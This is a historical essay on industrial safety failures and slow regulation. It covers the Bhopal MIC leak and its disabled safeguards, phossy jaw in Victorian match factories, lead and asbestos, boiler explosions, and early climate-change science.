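The Loss Prevention Bulletin estimates that 28 to 30 tonnes escaped, because the tank held roughly 40 tonnes beforehand and about 12.5 tonnes of residue remained in it. Many accounts instead say that about 40 tonnes escaped, and the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) gives over 40 tons.

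### The safeguards one by one

Union Carbide and Indian government scientists each investigated the plant. The scientists published their findings in *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985). The two inquiries disagreed about how the water got into the tank. But according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, they agreed that the refrigeration system had no coolant, the tank alarms did not work, the scrubber was idle, the flare was unusable and the water spray was ineffective.

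The refrigeration plant should have kept the MIC at about 0°C. Ayres and Rohatgi cite a chemist's figure that MIC reacts with itself up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Managers shut the refrigeration down in June 1984, apparently to save electricity, and by December the tank was at 15 to 20°C. Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, always kept its MIC at or below 5°C. Some Bhopal staff claimed that Union Carbide, the American parent company, had approved the shutdown, but the company denied it. According to the company's manual, cooling was meant to give people more time to notice a reaction and respond. It could not have prevented a reaction once water was in the tank.

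A temperature alarm should have alerted the control room. With the refrigeration off, the tank was always warmer than the alarm's setting, so staff disconnected the alarm and never reset it for a higher temperature. The tank had no high-pressure alarm.

Tank 619 was a spare that could take methyl isocyanate from another tank in an emergency, but nobody opened the valve to it. Its gauge showed it about 20% full, although it held less than a tonne and had room for 60.

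The scrubber was a tower in which a solution of caustic soda neutralised escaping gas. Staff had put it on standby on 23 October, after MIC production ended, so somebody had to start its pumps by hand. The supervisor did so during the leak, but the flow meter showed no flow. Union Carbide's investigators later thought the solution had probably flowed.

Gas that got past the scrubber should have gone to the flare tower, where a flame would have burned it. Workers had removed a corroded length of the pipe leading to the flare and had not replaced it.

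The water jets were the only equipment ready for use. They could knock down small amounts of gas up to 12 or 15 metres above the ground, about half the height of the vent. A jet working alone could reach 35 metres, but the water pressure was too low that night.

It is less clear how much these safeguards would have helped had they been working. Ayres and Rohatgi give two very different capacities for the scrubber: about eight tonnes an hour at full capacity, and a rated 86 kilograms an hour at moderate temperature and pressure. If 28 tonnes escaped over two hours, the scrubber could have neutralised more than half of it at the higher rate, but less than 1% at the lower. They also think lighting the flare would have caused a violent explosion, but Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm or even prevented it.

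Given this disagreement, it is too strong to claim that working equipment would have stopped the disaster. Refrigeration is the safeguard most likely to have helped. Ayres and Rohatgi believe the MIC would have escaped even with refrigeration, but cooling would have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time to find the cause while the tank was still intact.

The siren was the last protection for people outside the plant. The control room operator set it off at 12:50 a.m. Staff silenced it after five minutes, following company policy, and it did not sound at full blast again until 2:30. Ayres and Rohatgi call silencing it the worst error of the night and think it led to hundreds of deaths. Their own notes give reason to doubt this, because the siren went off about 20 times a week and the neighbours could not know what it meant. They were also safer indoors, breathing through a wet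 cloth, but nobody had told them. According to the United Nations University, the police told people to run, and many who did inhaled large amounts of gas, so a longer siren might have put more people in danger by sending them into the street.

### Counting the dead and injured

Nobody knows how many people died. The estimates below come from IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database*, AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024), Amnesty International's 2024 report *Bhopal* and two works already mentioned. IChemE and AIChE are the British and American professional bodies for chemical engineers.

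| Estimate of deaths | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2,153 | official toll | IChemE |
| 5,000 | first 48 hours | AIChE |
| at least 8,000 | first days | Eckerman and Børsen |
| up to 10,000 | first three days | Amnesty International |
| 15,248 | confirmed by the Indian government in a 2006 court document | Loss Prevention Bulletin |
| up to 20,000 | including lingering effects | AIChE |
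| more than 22,000 | all deaths from exposure up to 2024 | Amnesty International |

The death tolls differ partly because people went on dying of lung damage and other illnesses for years. But estimates for the first few days also vary widely. Nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town next to the plant. Eckerman and Børsen write that hospital assistants stopped counting when instructed to, and that police put some bodies in the Narmada river without registering them. Other people died after fleeing to the surrounding countryside, where nobody kept a systematic count. The earliest official figures are therefore almost certainly too low. The highest totals are uncertain because it is hard to judge which deaths the gas caused, years later and among poor people with other illnesses.

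Estimates of injuries vary even more. In 1987, Ayres and Rohatgi estimated 50,000 or more. The Indian government's figure in 2006 was 554,895, and Amnesty International believes that over half a million people have some permanent injury. Eckerman and Børsen estimate that 100,000 to 200,000 people may have permanent injuries. They also report that in 1986 the head of a government commission counted only 30,000 to 40,000 people with persistent disabilities. Some figures include any lasting effect, while others are closer to a count of people who could no longer live or work normally. Union Carbide's liability also depended on how serious and lasting the injuries were, and the company maintained that MIC could not cause permanent harm.

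### How the water got in

The Indian scientists blamed pipe washing. In their account, water from the hose passed through a leaking valve, entered a vent pipe shared with the tanks, rose about seven metres and travelled some 150 metres to tank 610. A metal plate called a slip blind should have sealed off the section being washed. The worker who washed the pipes said nobody had inserted one, and a supervisor found no instruction to do so on the maintenance sheet. The tank had also failed to hold pressure on 30 November and 1 December, so there was probably already a leak through which water could enter.

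Macleod summarises the objections. The water may not have had enough pressure to climb so high, closed valves blocked its path, and the shared pipe was dry when investigators drilled into its lowest point two months later. But hot gas from the tank could have dried the pipe, or the water could have run out through leaking joints, and nobody recorded exactly which valves were open.

Union Carbide blamed sabotage. In 1985 the company called a deliberate act possible, though its chairman, Warren Anderson, said he could not "impute malice", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. The claim was much firmer by 1988, when Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant the company had hired, argued at an engineering conference that somebody had connected a hose directly to the tank (Kalelkar, 1988, *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*). According to the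 company, a disgruntled worker wanted to spoil a batch of chemicals and did not intend a disaster.

The evidence for sabotage is circumstantial: a missing pressure gauge on the tank, a hose left running, altered log sheets and a commotion during the tea break. Everybody on the shift disputed it. CrimeTalk, a criminology website, points out that Kalelkar had belonged to Union Carbide's investigating team. The company relied heavily on later accounts because it could not interview the staff promptly, as its investigators complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*.

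India also had an interest in the outcome. The state government closed a judge's inquiry in December 1985, before the inquiry had produced a report. Fiona Macleod suggests in the Loss Prevention Bulletin that officials may have feared any finding against the local staff would weaken the claim for compensation.

The same issue describes a newer theory by the engineer Kenneth Bloch. Operators needed to pressurise tank 610 to empty it, but its vent valve would not close, because solid MIC had built up inside. Bloch thinks they tried to wash the valve in place, directly above the tank, and relied on a single hand-operated valve, which was also leaking, to keep the water out.

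Bloch's theory explains more of the evidence than the others. The workers sometimes removed gauges to attach hoses, which would account for the missing gauge without sabotage. The theory also gives them an ordinary reason to put water so close to the MIC. But it is a reconstruction made three decades later, and Macleod accepts that the exact route may never be known. She also discusses a slow leak over several weeks and a mix-up of nitrogen and water hoses. Critics of the mix-up theory say that the lines had different colours and nozzle sizes. Macleod replies that people still make such mistakes, citing an estimate that 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars.

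Which of these accounts is right affects who was to blame for the water, but it matters much less for the safeguards. A slip blind protects only against water from pipe washing, but refrigeration slows the reaction and a scrubber neutralises the gas whether the water entered by accident or on purpose. Union Carbide argued that no safety system can protect against malicious acts. A saboteur might also disable the safeguards, but nobody claims that a saboteur switched off the refrigeration in June or removed the pipe to the flare.

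### When one decision disables several safeguards

Multiple safeguards look very reliable if they fail independently. Suppose a plant has five, each out of service a tenth of the time for unrelated reasons. All five would be out together one 100,000th of the time (0.1⁵), or about five minutes a year.

Now suppose that a cost cut also disables all five for 1% of the time, or between three and four days a year. The chance of finding them all out becomes:

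0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

That is about a thousand times the earlier figure. The cut is a common cause, a single fault or decision that disables several safeguards at once. The cut is easy to miss because an inspector who checked the safeguards separately would find each one out of service 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. A sixth safeguard would make almost no difference if the same cut disabled it too.

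The Bhopal disaster had several causes. A cost-saving programme in 1983 made what Macleod calls savage cuts in staffing, maintenance and training, which left the night shift without a maintenance crew to fit a slip blind. Shutting down the refrigeration also made the temperature alarm useless. When MIC production stopped in October, the staff put the scrubber on standby, although tonnes of MIC were still in the tanks.

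Cost-cutting explains only some of the safeguard failures. The water jets had always been too low to reach a leak from the vent, and the siren policy was written for small leaks. But anyone who multiplied the failure rates of the refrigeration, alarm, scrubber and flare as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the danger.

### The warnings from 1982 onwards

The plant had already had serious accidents. In December 1981 a worker died after toxic liquid sprayed out during maintenance, and two leaks in 1982 burned others or sent them to hospital.

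In May 1982 a safety team from Union Carbide's headquarters found 61 hazards at the plant, 30 of them major, according to Eckerman and Børsen. Ayres and Rohatgi quote findings that workers cleaned filters without slip blinds, valves often leaked, and material from the scrubber could apparently contaminate the tank. The missing slip blinds and leaking valves were central to the dispute about the water two years later. But the team wrote that nothing it had seen required immediate correction, and in 1983 the plant's managers claimed that they had dealt with the problems or were doing so.

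The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 05* adds that staff already kept the refrigeration off most of the time and that the team did not comment on it. If that is right, the June 1984 shutdown made an existing practice permanent.

The workers' union put up 6,000 posters about the dangers, and one of its leaders went on hunger strike at the gate. The company dismissed the most active leaders. In September 1982, a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published his first warning of a disaster in a small weekly, as he recalls in Outlook's *Every Breath A Stranglehold*. He later wrote another article headlined "Bhopal on the edge of a volcano". Keswani also wrote to the state's chief minister, who assured the state assembly that he had inspected the plant and all was well, according to NDTV.

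The state's factory inspectors had little chance of finding out for themselves that the safeguards were out of service. Fifteen inspectors covered 8,000 factories, and they travelled by public transport. They regarded the Union Carbide plant as a model of safety compared with some others, because it had only one fatal accident in recent years. Past deaths were a poor measure of safety at a plant whose main danger was a single very large leak.

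Union Carbide received another warning less than three months before the disaster, this time about its Institute plant. Company specialists feared a runaway reaction in one of the plant's MIC tanks. They also thought workers there might be overconfident because they had dealt with earlier water contamination "with little or no problem" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03* asks why the company did not alert Bhopal, which stored the same chemical without refrigeration.

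If the 1982 audit counts as the first credible warning, the company had two and a half years to act. During that time it cut staff and switched off the refrigeration.

### Three theories of why plants fail

Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns systems whose parts interact in complex ways, so that a fault in one place causes trouble somewhere unexpected. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to intervene. He argues that small failures in such systems will sometimes combine into a disaster however hard people try to prevent it.

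Bhopal had complex interactions. The pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks leaked, so the staff used nitrogen pressure instead. That diverted nitrogen from the vent pipes, where it had kept out air and moisture. The pipes rusted, the rust helped MIC form solid deposits, and the deposits stopped valves from closing. Workers then washed out the deposits with water, even though water must never reach the tank. The staff could not easily have foreseen this sequence when they replaced the leaking pumps with nitrogen pressure.

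Bhopal fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling less well, because there was time to intervene. By midnight the reaction could not be stopped, but the MIC had been in the tank for six weeks, and workers left the drip they found that evening until after the tea break. Perrow did not treat Bhopal as a normal accident, because he blamed it on large mistakes and his theory is about small ones.

Ayres and Rohatgi's account of Bhopal is closer to Perrow's theory than Perrow's own account is. They call fail-safe design a contradiction in terms, because even a practised operator will make a mistake at least once in 10,000 opportunities, and perhaps one time in four in a life-threatening emergency. This is a fair point about the supervisor and the siren, but it does not excuse leaving the refrigeration plant off for five months.

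Research on high-reliability organisations began in the 1980s, when a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied why aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations seemed to have fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. The people who ran them paid attention to small faults, trained constantly, kept spare staff and equipment, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank.

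Bhopal's managers did almost the reverse. They treated leaks as routine, cut training, reduced the crew and dismissed workers who complained. The plant had once hired graduates in chemistry or engineering and trained them for six months, but it lowered these standards when it began losing money. The comparison describes the failures well, though almost any organisation looks unreliable after a disaster. It does little to explain why the managers behaved this way. An aircraft carrier does not have to make a profit, but the Bhopal plant was losing money and had weeks left to run, so its managers had little commercial reason to pay for spare staff.

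Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance comes from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they became more willing to accept damage that the original design did not allow. A group can drift far from its standards in this way without anybody deciding to be reckless.

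Much of the evidence from Bhopal fits this pattern. Staff had smelled so many small leaks that they thought another could wait, and had seen so many faulty gauges that they took a rising pressure reading for another fault. They had washed pipes without slip blinds before, and nothing had happened. The audit of a different plant, at Institute, describes the same danger.

Normalisation explains why the night shift did not react sooner, but it explains the managers' decisions less well. The engineers Vaughan studied largely shared the belief that the damage was acceptable. At Bhopal, the union said publicly that conditions were not acceptable, and the company dismissed the union's leaders. Switching off the refrigeration broke a written rule, apparently to save money on electricity. The missing safeguards resulted more from cost-cutting and from managers who could ignore objections than from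 normalisation.

### What you don't have can't leak

All these theories assume that the MIC was in the tank. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, questioned whether it needed to be there. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Kletz writes in *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (Chemical Processing, 2009) that the main lesson of Flixborough was to keep smaller amounts of dangerous material, under the slogan "What you don't have can't leak".

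In inherently safer design, engineers try to remove or shrink a hazard before adding equipment to control it. They can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one or run the process under milder conditions. Kletz notes that storing MIC was convenient but not essential. The plant could have used it as it was made, and then the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Even an hour's supply at the pesticide unit's top rate would have been about 125 kilograms, compared with the 41,000 in tank 610.

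Chemical companies could keep smaller stocks of dangerous intermediates, or none, and according to Kletz, many did so within a year of Bhopal. Eliminating a stock also avoids the problem of common causes, because a plant with no storage tank has no tank safeguards for a budget cut to disable.

Reducing or replacing hazardous materials has drawbacks. Without a stock of an intermediate chemical between two units, a breakdown in either unit stops the other. Some processes are hard to run with smaller quantities, and one company that tried to reduce the quantities in the Flixborough process gave up. Replacing one substance can also introduce another hazard, as a large store of phosgene would have done if Union Carbide had returned to making Sevin without MIC.

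## Victorian factories and the slow control of known diseases

Victorian match makers could have removed their worst hazard by replacing one ingredient, white phosphorus. By 1845, doctors had described the damage it did to workers' jaws, and by 1865, chemists had shown that a much safer form of phosphorus would also light a match. But white phosphorus stayed legal in British match factories until the end of 1909.

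### How white phosphorus destroyed the jaw

White phosphorus, which older documents often call yellow, is poisonous to breathe or swallow. Match manufacturers began using it in 1833, and a match tipped with it would light on almost any surface. Red phosphorus is a less dangerous form of the same element, but matches made with it light only on a prepared surface, such as the strip on a box of safety matches.

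Wood's *Report on the Manufacture of Matches* (1902) describes the usual match head as a paste of glue, potassium chlorate and powdered glass with about 5% white phosphorus. Men and boys did most of the dipping and breathed the fumes from the warm paste. Women and girls boxed the matches and got phosphorus on their hands.

The disease, known as phossy jaw, usually appeared after some years in the trade. Devlin's *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (2023) explains that many victims first had a toothache. They had the tooth out, the socket didn't heal, and the bone around it died and became infected. Pieces of dead jaw came away over months or years, and surgeons sometimes cut out the whole lower jaw. Newspapers in the 1890s reported that a patient's breath and dead bone glowed in a dark room.

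At Bryant and May, a large match firm in east London, almost one in five of the recorded cases between 1882 and 1897 were fatal, according to The National Archives' *The 1888 matchgirls' strike*. Fischer reports mortality as high as 40%.

Doctors knew early on that the disease entered through bad teeth. A medical note of 1862, *Phosphorus Necrosis*, reports a lecture in which the surgeon Paget said that phosphorus fumes did not harm people with sound teeth and gums. Experimenters had kept rabbits in the fumes, and only those with broken teeth or exposed bone fell ill.

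Stockman's *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw*, published in 1899, attributed the disease to tuberculosis instead. Stockman found tuberculosis bacteria in pus from all six patients he tested. Bryant and May's surgeon supplied the samples. He also kept four rabbits with exposed jawbones in clean hutches full of fumes, and none developed the disease. Stockman concluded that the fumes only weakened the bone, and that the infection came from outside the factory, where no workshop rule could control it. But if the fumes made the bone vulnerable to infection, removing them would still have protected the workers.

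The mechanism is still unknown, according to Devlin. *Mitigating osteonecrosis of the jaw (ONJ) through preventive dental care* accepts a modern theory that the phosphorus turned into compounds like bisphosphonates, drugs for weak bones that can also damage the jaw. Devlin doubts this because the drugs slow the breakdown of bone, whereas dead bone from match workers was porous and badly eaten away. He suspects that workers carried the paste to their gums on their fingers. Even without knowing the mechanism, officials could see that almost nobody outside the match trade got the disease.

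### From the first cases to the ban

The Vienna doctor Lorinser published nine cases in 1845, five of them fatal. Doctors in Manchester and London soon reported others. In 1865 another medical note, *Phosphor-Necrosis*, argued that red phosphorus worked well enough that the law could prohibit the white form. Finland prohibited it in 1872, Denmark in 1874 and France in 1897, according to Fischer. The Finnish ban may have been incomplete at first, because Finlex, the official database of Finnish law, lists a 1921 ban on making, importing and selling white phosphorus matches as an amendment to the 1872 proclamation.

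Britain had factory inspectors long before it had rules about phosphorus. The Factory Act of 1833 created the first professional inspectorate, with four inspectors for all the country's textile mills, whose main task was to enforce limits on children's hours. An Act of 1844 required fences around dangerous machinery. Parliament turned to diseases in the "dangerous trades" only much later, and its bias towards safety over health lasted into the twentieth century, as *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) explains.

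In the summer of 1888, some 1,400 women and girls walked out of Bryant and May's factory. The firm had pressed its workers to contradict an article by the socialist Annie Besant about their pay and conditions, and had sacked or withheld work from several it suspected of involvement. The strikers won the end of wage fines and the return of the sacked worker. ENT & Audiology News' *The matchgirls and phossy jaw* adds that the firm agreed to provide rooms for eating away from the phosphorus, but the firm kept making matches with white phosphorus.

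In 1893 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for factories, imposed special rules on 22 match factories. The factories had to provide ventilation, hot water and soap. Workers with toothache or a swollen jaw had to see a doctor at the firm's expense, and nobody who had lost a tooth could return to dipping or boxing until a doctor certified that the jaw had healed. Firms also had to report cases to the inspectors, and Parliament repeated this duty in an Act of 1895.

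Compulsory reporting seems to have greatly increased the number of recorded cases. Wood counts 105 from 1880 to 1900, 19 of them fatal. A report to Parliament that Devlin cites gives 36 for 1894–97, and Wood's yearly figures for 1898–1900 add another 32. That leaves 37 for the fourteen years from 1880 to 1893, or between two and three a year, compared with nearly ten a year afterwards. The figures come from different returns and may not be exactly comparable. But the disease is unlikely to have become almost four times as common while factories were improving their ventilation, so many earlier cases probably went unreported.

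Bryant and May hid cases even after the law required it to report them. The death of a worker named Cornelius Lean in the spring of 1898 led inspectors to seventeen unreported cases. The National Archives' *The match girls strike* reproduces a newspaper report of the prosecution that followed. The inspector, Vaughan, told the court that six workers had died since 1893 and eleven more were ill. The works doctor had been reporting on the eleven to the firm every week, while the firm assured inspectors it had no cases.

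The magistrate called it a very bad case and imposed the full penalty, which came to £25 9s with costs. Devlin describes this as a fine for failing to report 17 cases, but the sums in The National Archives' extract suggest that it covered only one. The magistrate set £10 for breaking the special rules and £5 for each failure to report, plus costs of £5 5s on the first summons and two shillings on each of the others. These add up to £25 9s only if there were two failures to report. The charges were that the firm had not reported one case, apparently Lean's, to the inspector or to the official surgeon. If so, the firm was not fined for hiding the other 16 cases.

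After the prosecution, reported cases fell from 21 in 1898 to 8 in 1899, 3 in 1900 and 4 in 1901. By then Bryant and May had announced that it was giving up white phosphorus.

Seven European countries signed a convention at Berne in September 1906 that banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, confirmed in Parliament that the British government had told its delegates not to sign (Hansard, 1906). On 21 December 1908, however, Parliament passed a ban, and Britain joined the convention a week later, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909).

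UK Parliament's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* (1908) banned manufacture and import from 1 January 1910 and let shopkeepers go on selling the matches for another year. One MP wanted to give shopkeepers until 1912 because a grocer in Peterborough had telegraphed that he had three years' stock, but the Commons refused. Popular accounts date the British ban to 1908 or 1910, and Devlin writes that the Act came into force in 1908.

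The United States did not join the convention. The reformer John Andrews found 100 cases in 15 American match factories and published photographs of the victims. In April 1912, Congress then taxed white phosphorus matches so heavily that nobody could make them profitably, according to the US Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*.

Lorinser's report of 1845 is a sound starting date for the response lag, because it described specific deaths in a specific trade and doctors elsewhere soon confirmed it. The end date is more debatable:

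| The clock stops with | Year | Years since Lorinser's report |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's ban | 1872 | 27 |
| Britain's first special rules | 1893 | 48 |
| The fall in British reported cases | 1899 | 54 |
| Britain's ban in force | 1910 | 65 |
| The American tax law | 1912 | 67 |

The best estimate for Britain is 54 years. Nobody has shown that the 1893 rules alone reduced the disease. The 1898 count probably included old cases that inspectors had just uncovered, which exaggerates the fall that followed. But the later rate of three or four cases a year is also well below the average of nine for 1894–97, so the harm did decline before the ban. The figure of 27 years for Finland assumes that its government enforced the law.

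### Why the ban took so long

The workers most at risk had little power. Wood counts 1,521 people working in phosphorus processes in 1897. Of these, 1,276 were women and girls, who could not vote for Parliament. Bryant and May reportedly stopped the wages of workers who went to a hospital instead of the company doctor. Workers also had reason to hide symptoms, because anyone who reported them had to stop working. Employers could challenge new rules in arbitration, and in 1900 the match workers' union was still demanding to take part. Many of Bryant and May's shareholders were prominent people, including politicians. None of this shows how much sooner a ban would have come if the workers had been richer or had the vote. The strike shows that they could win concessions by stopping production, but ending fines probably cost the firm much less than giving up its main product would have.

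The evidence is firmest for concealment, because Bryant and May admitted it when inspectors confronted the firm. A court fined another match maker, Moreland and Sons, for the same offence in 1894. Bryant and May accounted for about half of all the cases Wood counts, so its concealment could make the disease look rare. Doctors could be misled too. A medical note of 1890, *Phosphorus Necrosis*, called the disease rare because red phosphorus had almost universally replaced white, but Wood's figures show that British match makers were using 60 tons of white phosphorus a year and less than four of red.

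Manufacturers also feared that a ban would hand their export trade to foreign competitors. An 1899 newspaper that Devlin quotes gives this as the reason not to ban white phosphorus, as does Wood. In the 1908 debate, recorded in Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*, a former Home Secretary asked what Japan and the United States intended to do. The fear was clearly real but may not have been decisive, since Parliament passed the ban while the United States was still outside the convention, and banning imports protected British makers only in their home market.

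The timing fits better with the arrival of a good substitute. Customers wanted matches that would strike anywhere, and campaigns to persuade them to choose safety matches had little success. Red phosphorus matches were also said to spoil in the tropics, where Britain sold many of its exports. By 1901 Bryant and May had a strike-anywhere match without white phosphorus, but the recipe was a trade secret, and a ban would have given the few firms with patents an advantage over the rest. Gladstone told the Commons in 1908 that the patent holders had agreed to let other makers use their processes for a nominal fee. The Act allowed the Board of Trade to order a licence if they refused. In the United States, the Diamond Match Company gave up its exclusive rights to a harmless substitute around the time of the tax.

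Finland, however, banned white phosphorus decades before Bryant and May had its new match. A government could act without a perfect substitute if it was willing to inconvenience customers and manufacturers. Wood also thought the special rules had encouraged firms to look for a safer match, because they found one only after the rules came in. If he was right, waiting for a substitute before regulating may have delayed its discovery.

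### Whether the Home Office acted reasonably

The historian Peter Bartrip takes a more favourable view of the Home Office, arguing that it acted reasonably on what it knew. His 2002 book on the dangerous trades covers phosphorus, lead, arsenic and anthrax. History of OSH's *Reading List* calls it the first in-depth study of occupational health in the period.

Considerable evidence supports this view. Officials knew of 19 deaths in 21 years, and medical experts disagreed about whether fumes or dirty hands were the main danger. Better ventilation and stricter rules reduced the number of reported cases. Even Wood, whose report was for the Fabian Society, a socialist group that had taken up the match workers' cause, opposed a ban in 1902 unless other countries agreed to one. By 1908 ten British factories still used white phosphorus, and they had reported five cases in five years, all at one factory.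 Gladstone said that the low numbers depended on constant watchfulness and that further rules would have cost the trade more than a ban, but he did not claim that the existing rules had failed.

The defence is much stronger for the years after 1898 than for those before. The earlier figures were low partly because firms hid cases, and the Moreland prosecution of 1894 had already given officials reason to doubt what firms told them. The known cases were also less rare than they seemed. Devlin divides the 36 cases of 1894–97 among 3,134 workers, which gives about 1%, but Wood shows that half of those people did not work with phosphorus. Among the 1,521 who did, the rate is more than 2% in four years. Relying on the firms' returns was reasonable only if officials had no practical way to check them, and the inspectors of 1898 found the truth by questioning the workers.

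### Lead and asbestos

Phosphorus poisoning was easy to trace because it came from one trade and left an unmistakable wound. But lead poisoned people in dozens of trades, and nobody had a full list of the trades involved. American doctors did not regard industrial disease as a serious problem. When the physician Alice Hamilton looked for American research on it in the early 1900s, she found almost nothing, although European journals had plenty.

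Hamilton led an investigation for the state of Illinois whose results came out in 1911. She followed one hospital patient back to a factory that enamelled bathroom fittings, an industry that nobody had thought of as a source of lead. In one enamelware plant she examined 148 men and found that 92 definitely or probably had lead poisoning. Many lead workers were immigrants whom nobody had warned. A young Bulgarian who emptied pans of white lead powder fell severely ill after five weeks. A man who made red lead paste for batteries used to wet his fingers in his mouth and was badly poisoned after ten days.

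A duty to report would not have identified all these men, since an employer or doctor can only report a disease he recognises. Hamilton's inquiry led to a law faster than the match workers' cases had. Illinois passed its Occupational Disease Act in the same year as her report, although legislators had rejected an earlier bill that would have made employers post warnings in workers' own languages.

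Lucy Deane warned about asbestos in 1898, the year of the Bryant and May prosecution. Phosphorus cases fell within two years of the trial, but asbestos workers waited decades for any control of the dust. Factory inspectors gave both warnings, so a failure to inspect does not fully explain the delay. By 1898 the phosphorus inspectors had half a century of published cases and a law that made hiding a case an offence, while Deane had some injured workers and a microscope slide. Lung damage from dust was also much easier to confuse with other illnesses than the loss of a jaw from phosphorus poisoning.

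### Exploding boilers

Boiler explosions were impossible to hide and often killed people in public, yet governments took about as long to control boilers as to control phosphorus. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson describes this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

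James Watt built low-pressure steam engines and campaigned against high-pressure ones because he thought them too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Boilers began to burst on steamboats and in factories. Engineers added safety valves to release steam and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The designers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and they had assumed that owners and operators would be careful. The operators had little training, and they could get more work done by overriding the safeguards.

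In 1817 a committee of the British Parliament recommended frequent boiler inspections, but nobody put the proposal into effect. In the United States, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Both countries passed laws making negligent owners compensate the families of dead passengers, but these laws set no standards for boilers or engineers and did not reduce explosions. In 1852, 35 years after the British committee reported, Congress passed a law that did reduce steamboat accidents. That delay was eight years longer than Finland's in banning white phosphorus. The law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to explode.

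Britain enforced high standards for boilers in the later nineteenth century. By 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people a year there and 383 in the United States. The United States had roughly twice as many people, which explains only a small part of the difference. Deaths per boiler would be a better comparison.

Insurance companies probably contributed to the improvement, because a company that has to pay when a boiler bursts has a good reason to examine it first. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) came out of this work. Marten was chief engineer of the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company, which collected reports of explosions and let him publish them, so engineers elsewhere could learn from the accidents. It is hard to say how many lives the insurers saved, because Britain was also enforcing stricter standards.

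American insurance for injured workers is a better example of how insurers can help. In 1911, states began requiring employers to pay into compensation schemes, and many insurers charged employers less if their workplaces were safer. The US Department of Labor concludes that the savings were too small to matter to most employers, but that the insurers' inspectors helped them remove dangerous conditions. The difference between prices and inspections also matters for proposals to insure AI developers.

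Leveson wrote her essay to warn software engineers, who she thought were also building dangerous systems faster than they could understand them. Her main example is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its makers left out the usual hardware safeguards because they trusted the software to do the same job. The machine gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the company finally put hardware safeguards back.

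Leveson prefers the example of Elihu Thomson, an engineer who promoted safety devices for high-voltage electricity in the 1880s, to Watt's outright opposition to high-pressure steam, which only delayed the technology in Britain. But the history of boilers shows that safety devices can fail for decades if nobody understands the hazard. The US government's first grant for technological research helped pay for a six-year study of boiler explosions by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. The researchers disproved several popular theories of why boilers burst and recommended safer designs and a law to enforce them.

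## Climate change from the first calculation to the treaties

The coal burned in Victorian boilers released carbon dioxide, which did no visible harm for decades. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius published a calculation of how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature. He was trying to explain the ice ages, and he thought a warmer world would be a better one, so his calculation was not the warning that popular accounts often say governments ignored for a century. Governments adopted the first climate treaty in 1992.

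### Two early calculations

The ground gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and water vapour in the air absorb some of it and send part of that back down, which warms the surface. Arrhenius asked whether a fall in carbon dioxide could have caused an ice age. He regarded climate research as a hobby, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius*.

In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), Svante Arrhenius worked out by hand how temperatures at different latitudes would change if the amount of carbon dioxide fell by a third, doubled or tripled. He calculated that doubling it would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C, and expected industry to need thousands of years to change the air that much. By 1908 he had shortened this to centuries because people were burning more coal. He looked forward to milder weather and larger harvests.

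Most physicists soon dropped the theory. In 1900 an experiment by Knut Ångström seemed to show that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would change little. The objection was wrong because heat escapes to space from high, thin air, where extra carbon dioxide still makes a difference. Physicists did not establish this until the 1950s.

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, revived the theory in 1938. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, he estimated that people had added 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that about three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was warming the Earth by 0.003°C a year. Records from 200 weather stations showed a rise of about 0.005°C a year.

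Callendar's advance was to argue that human activity had already begun to change the climate. *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on his paper, credits him with the first claim that humans could change the climate, but Arrhenius had already considered the effect of burning coal. Callendar welcomed the change because he thought it would help northern farmers and hold back the glaciers.

### From Mauna Loa to the Charney report

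Callendar had to rely on scattered measurements of carbon dioxide, and many scientists assumed that the oceans would absorb whatever industry emitted. In March 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas continuously on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from factories and forests. The annual average was about 316 parts per million (ppm) in 1959 and has risen every year since.

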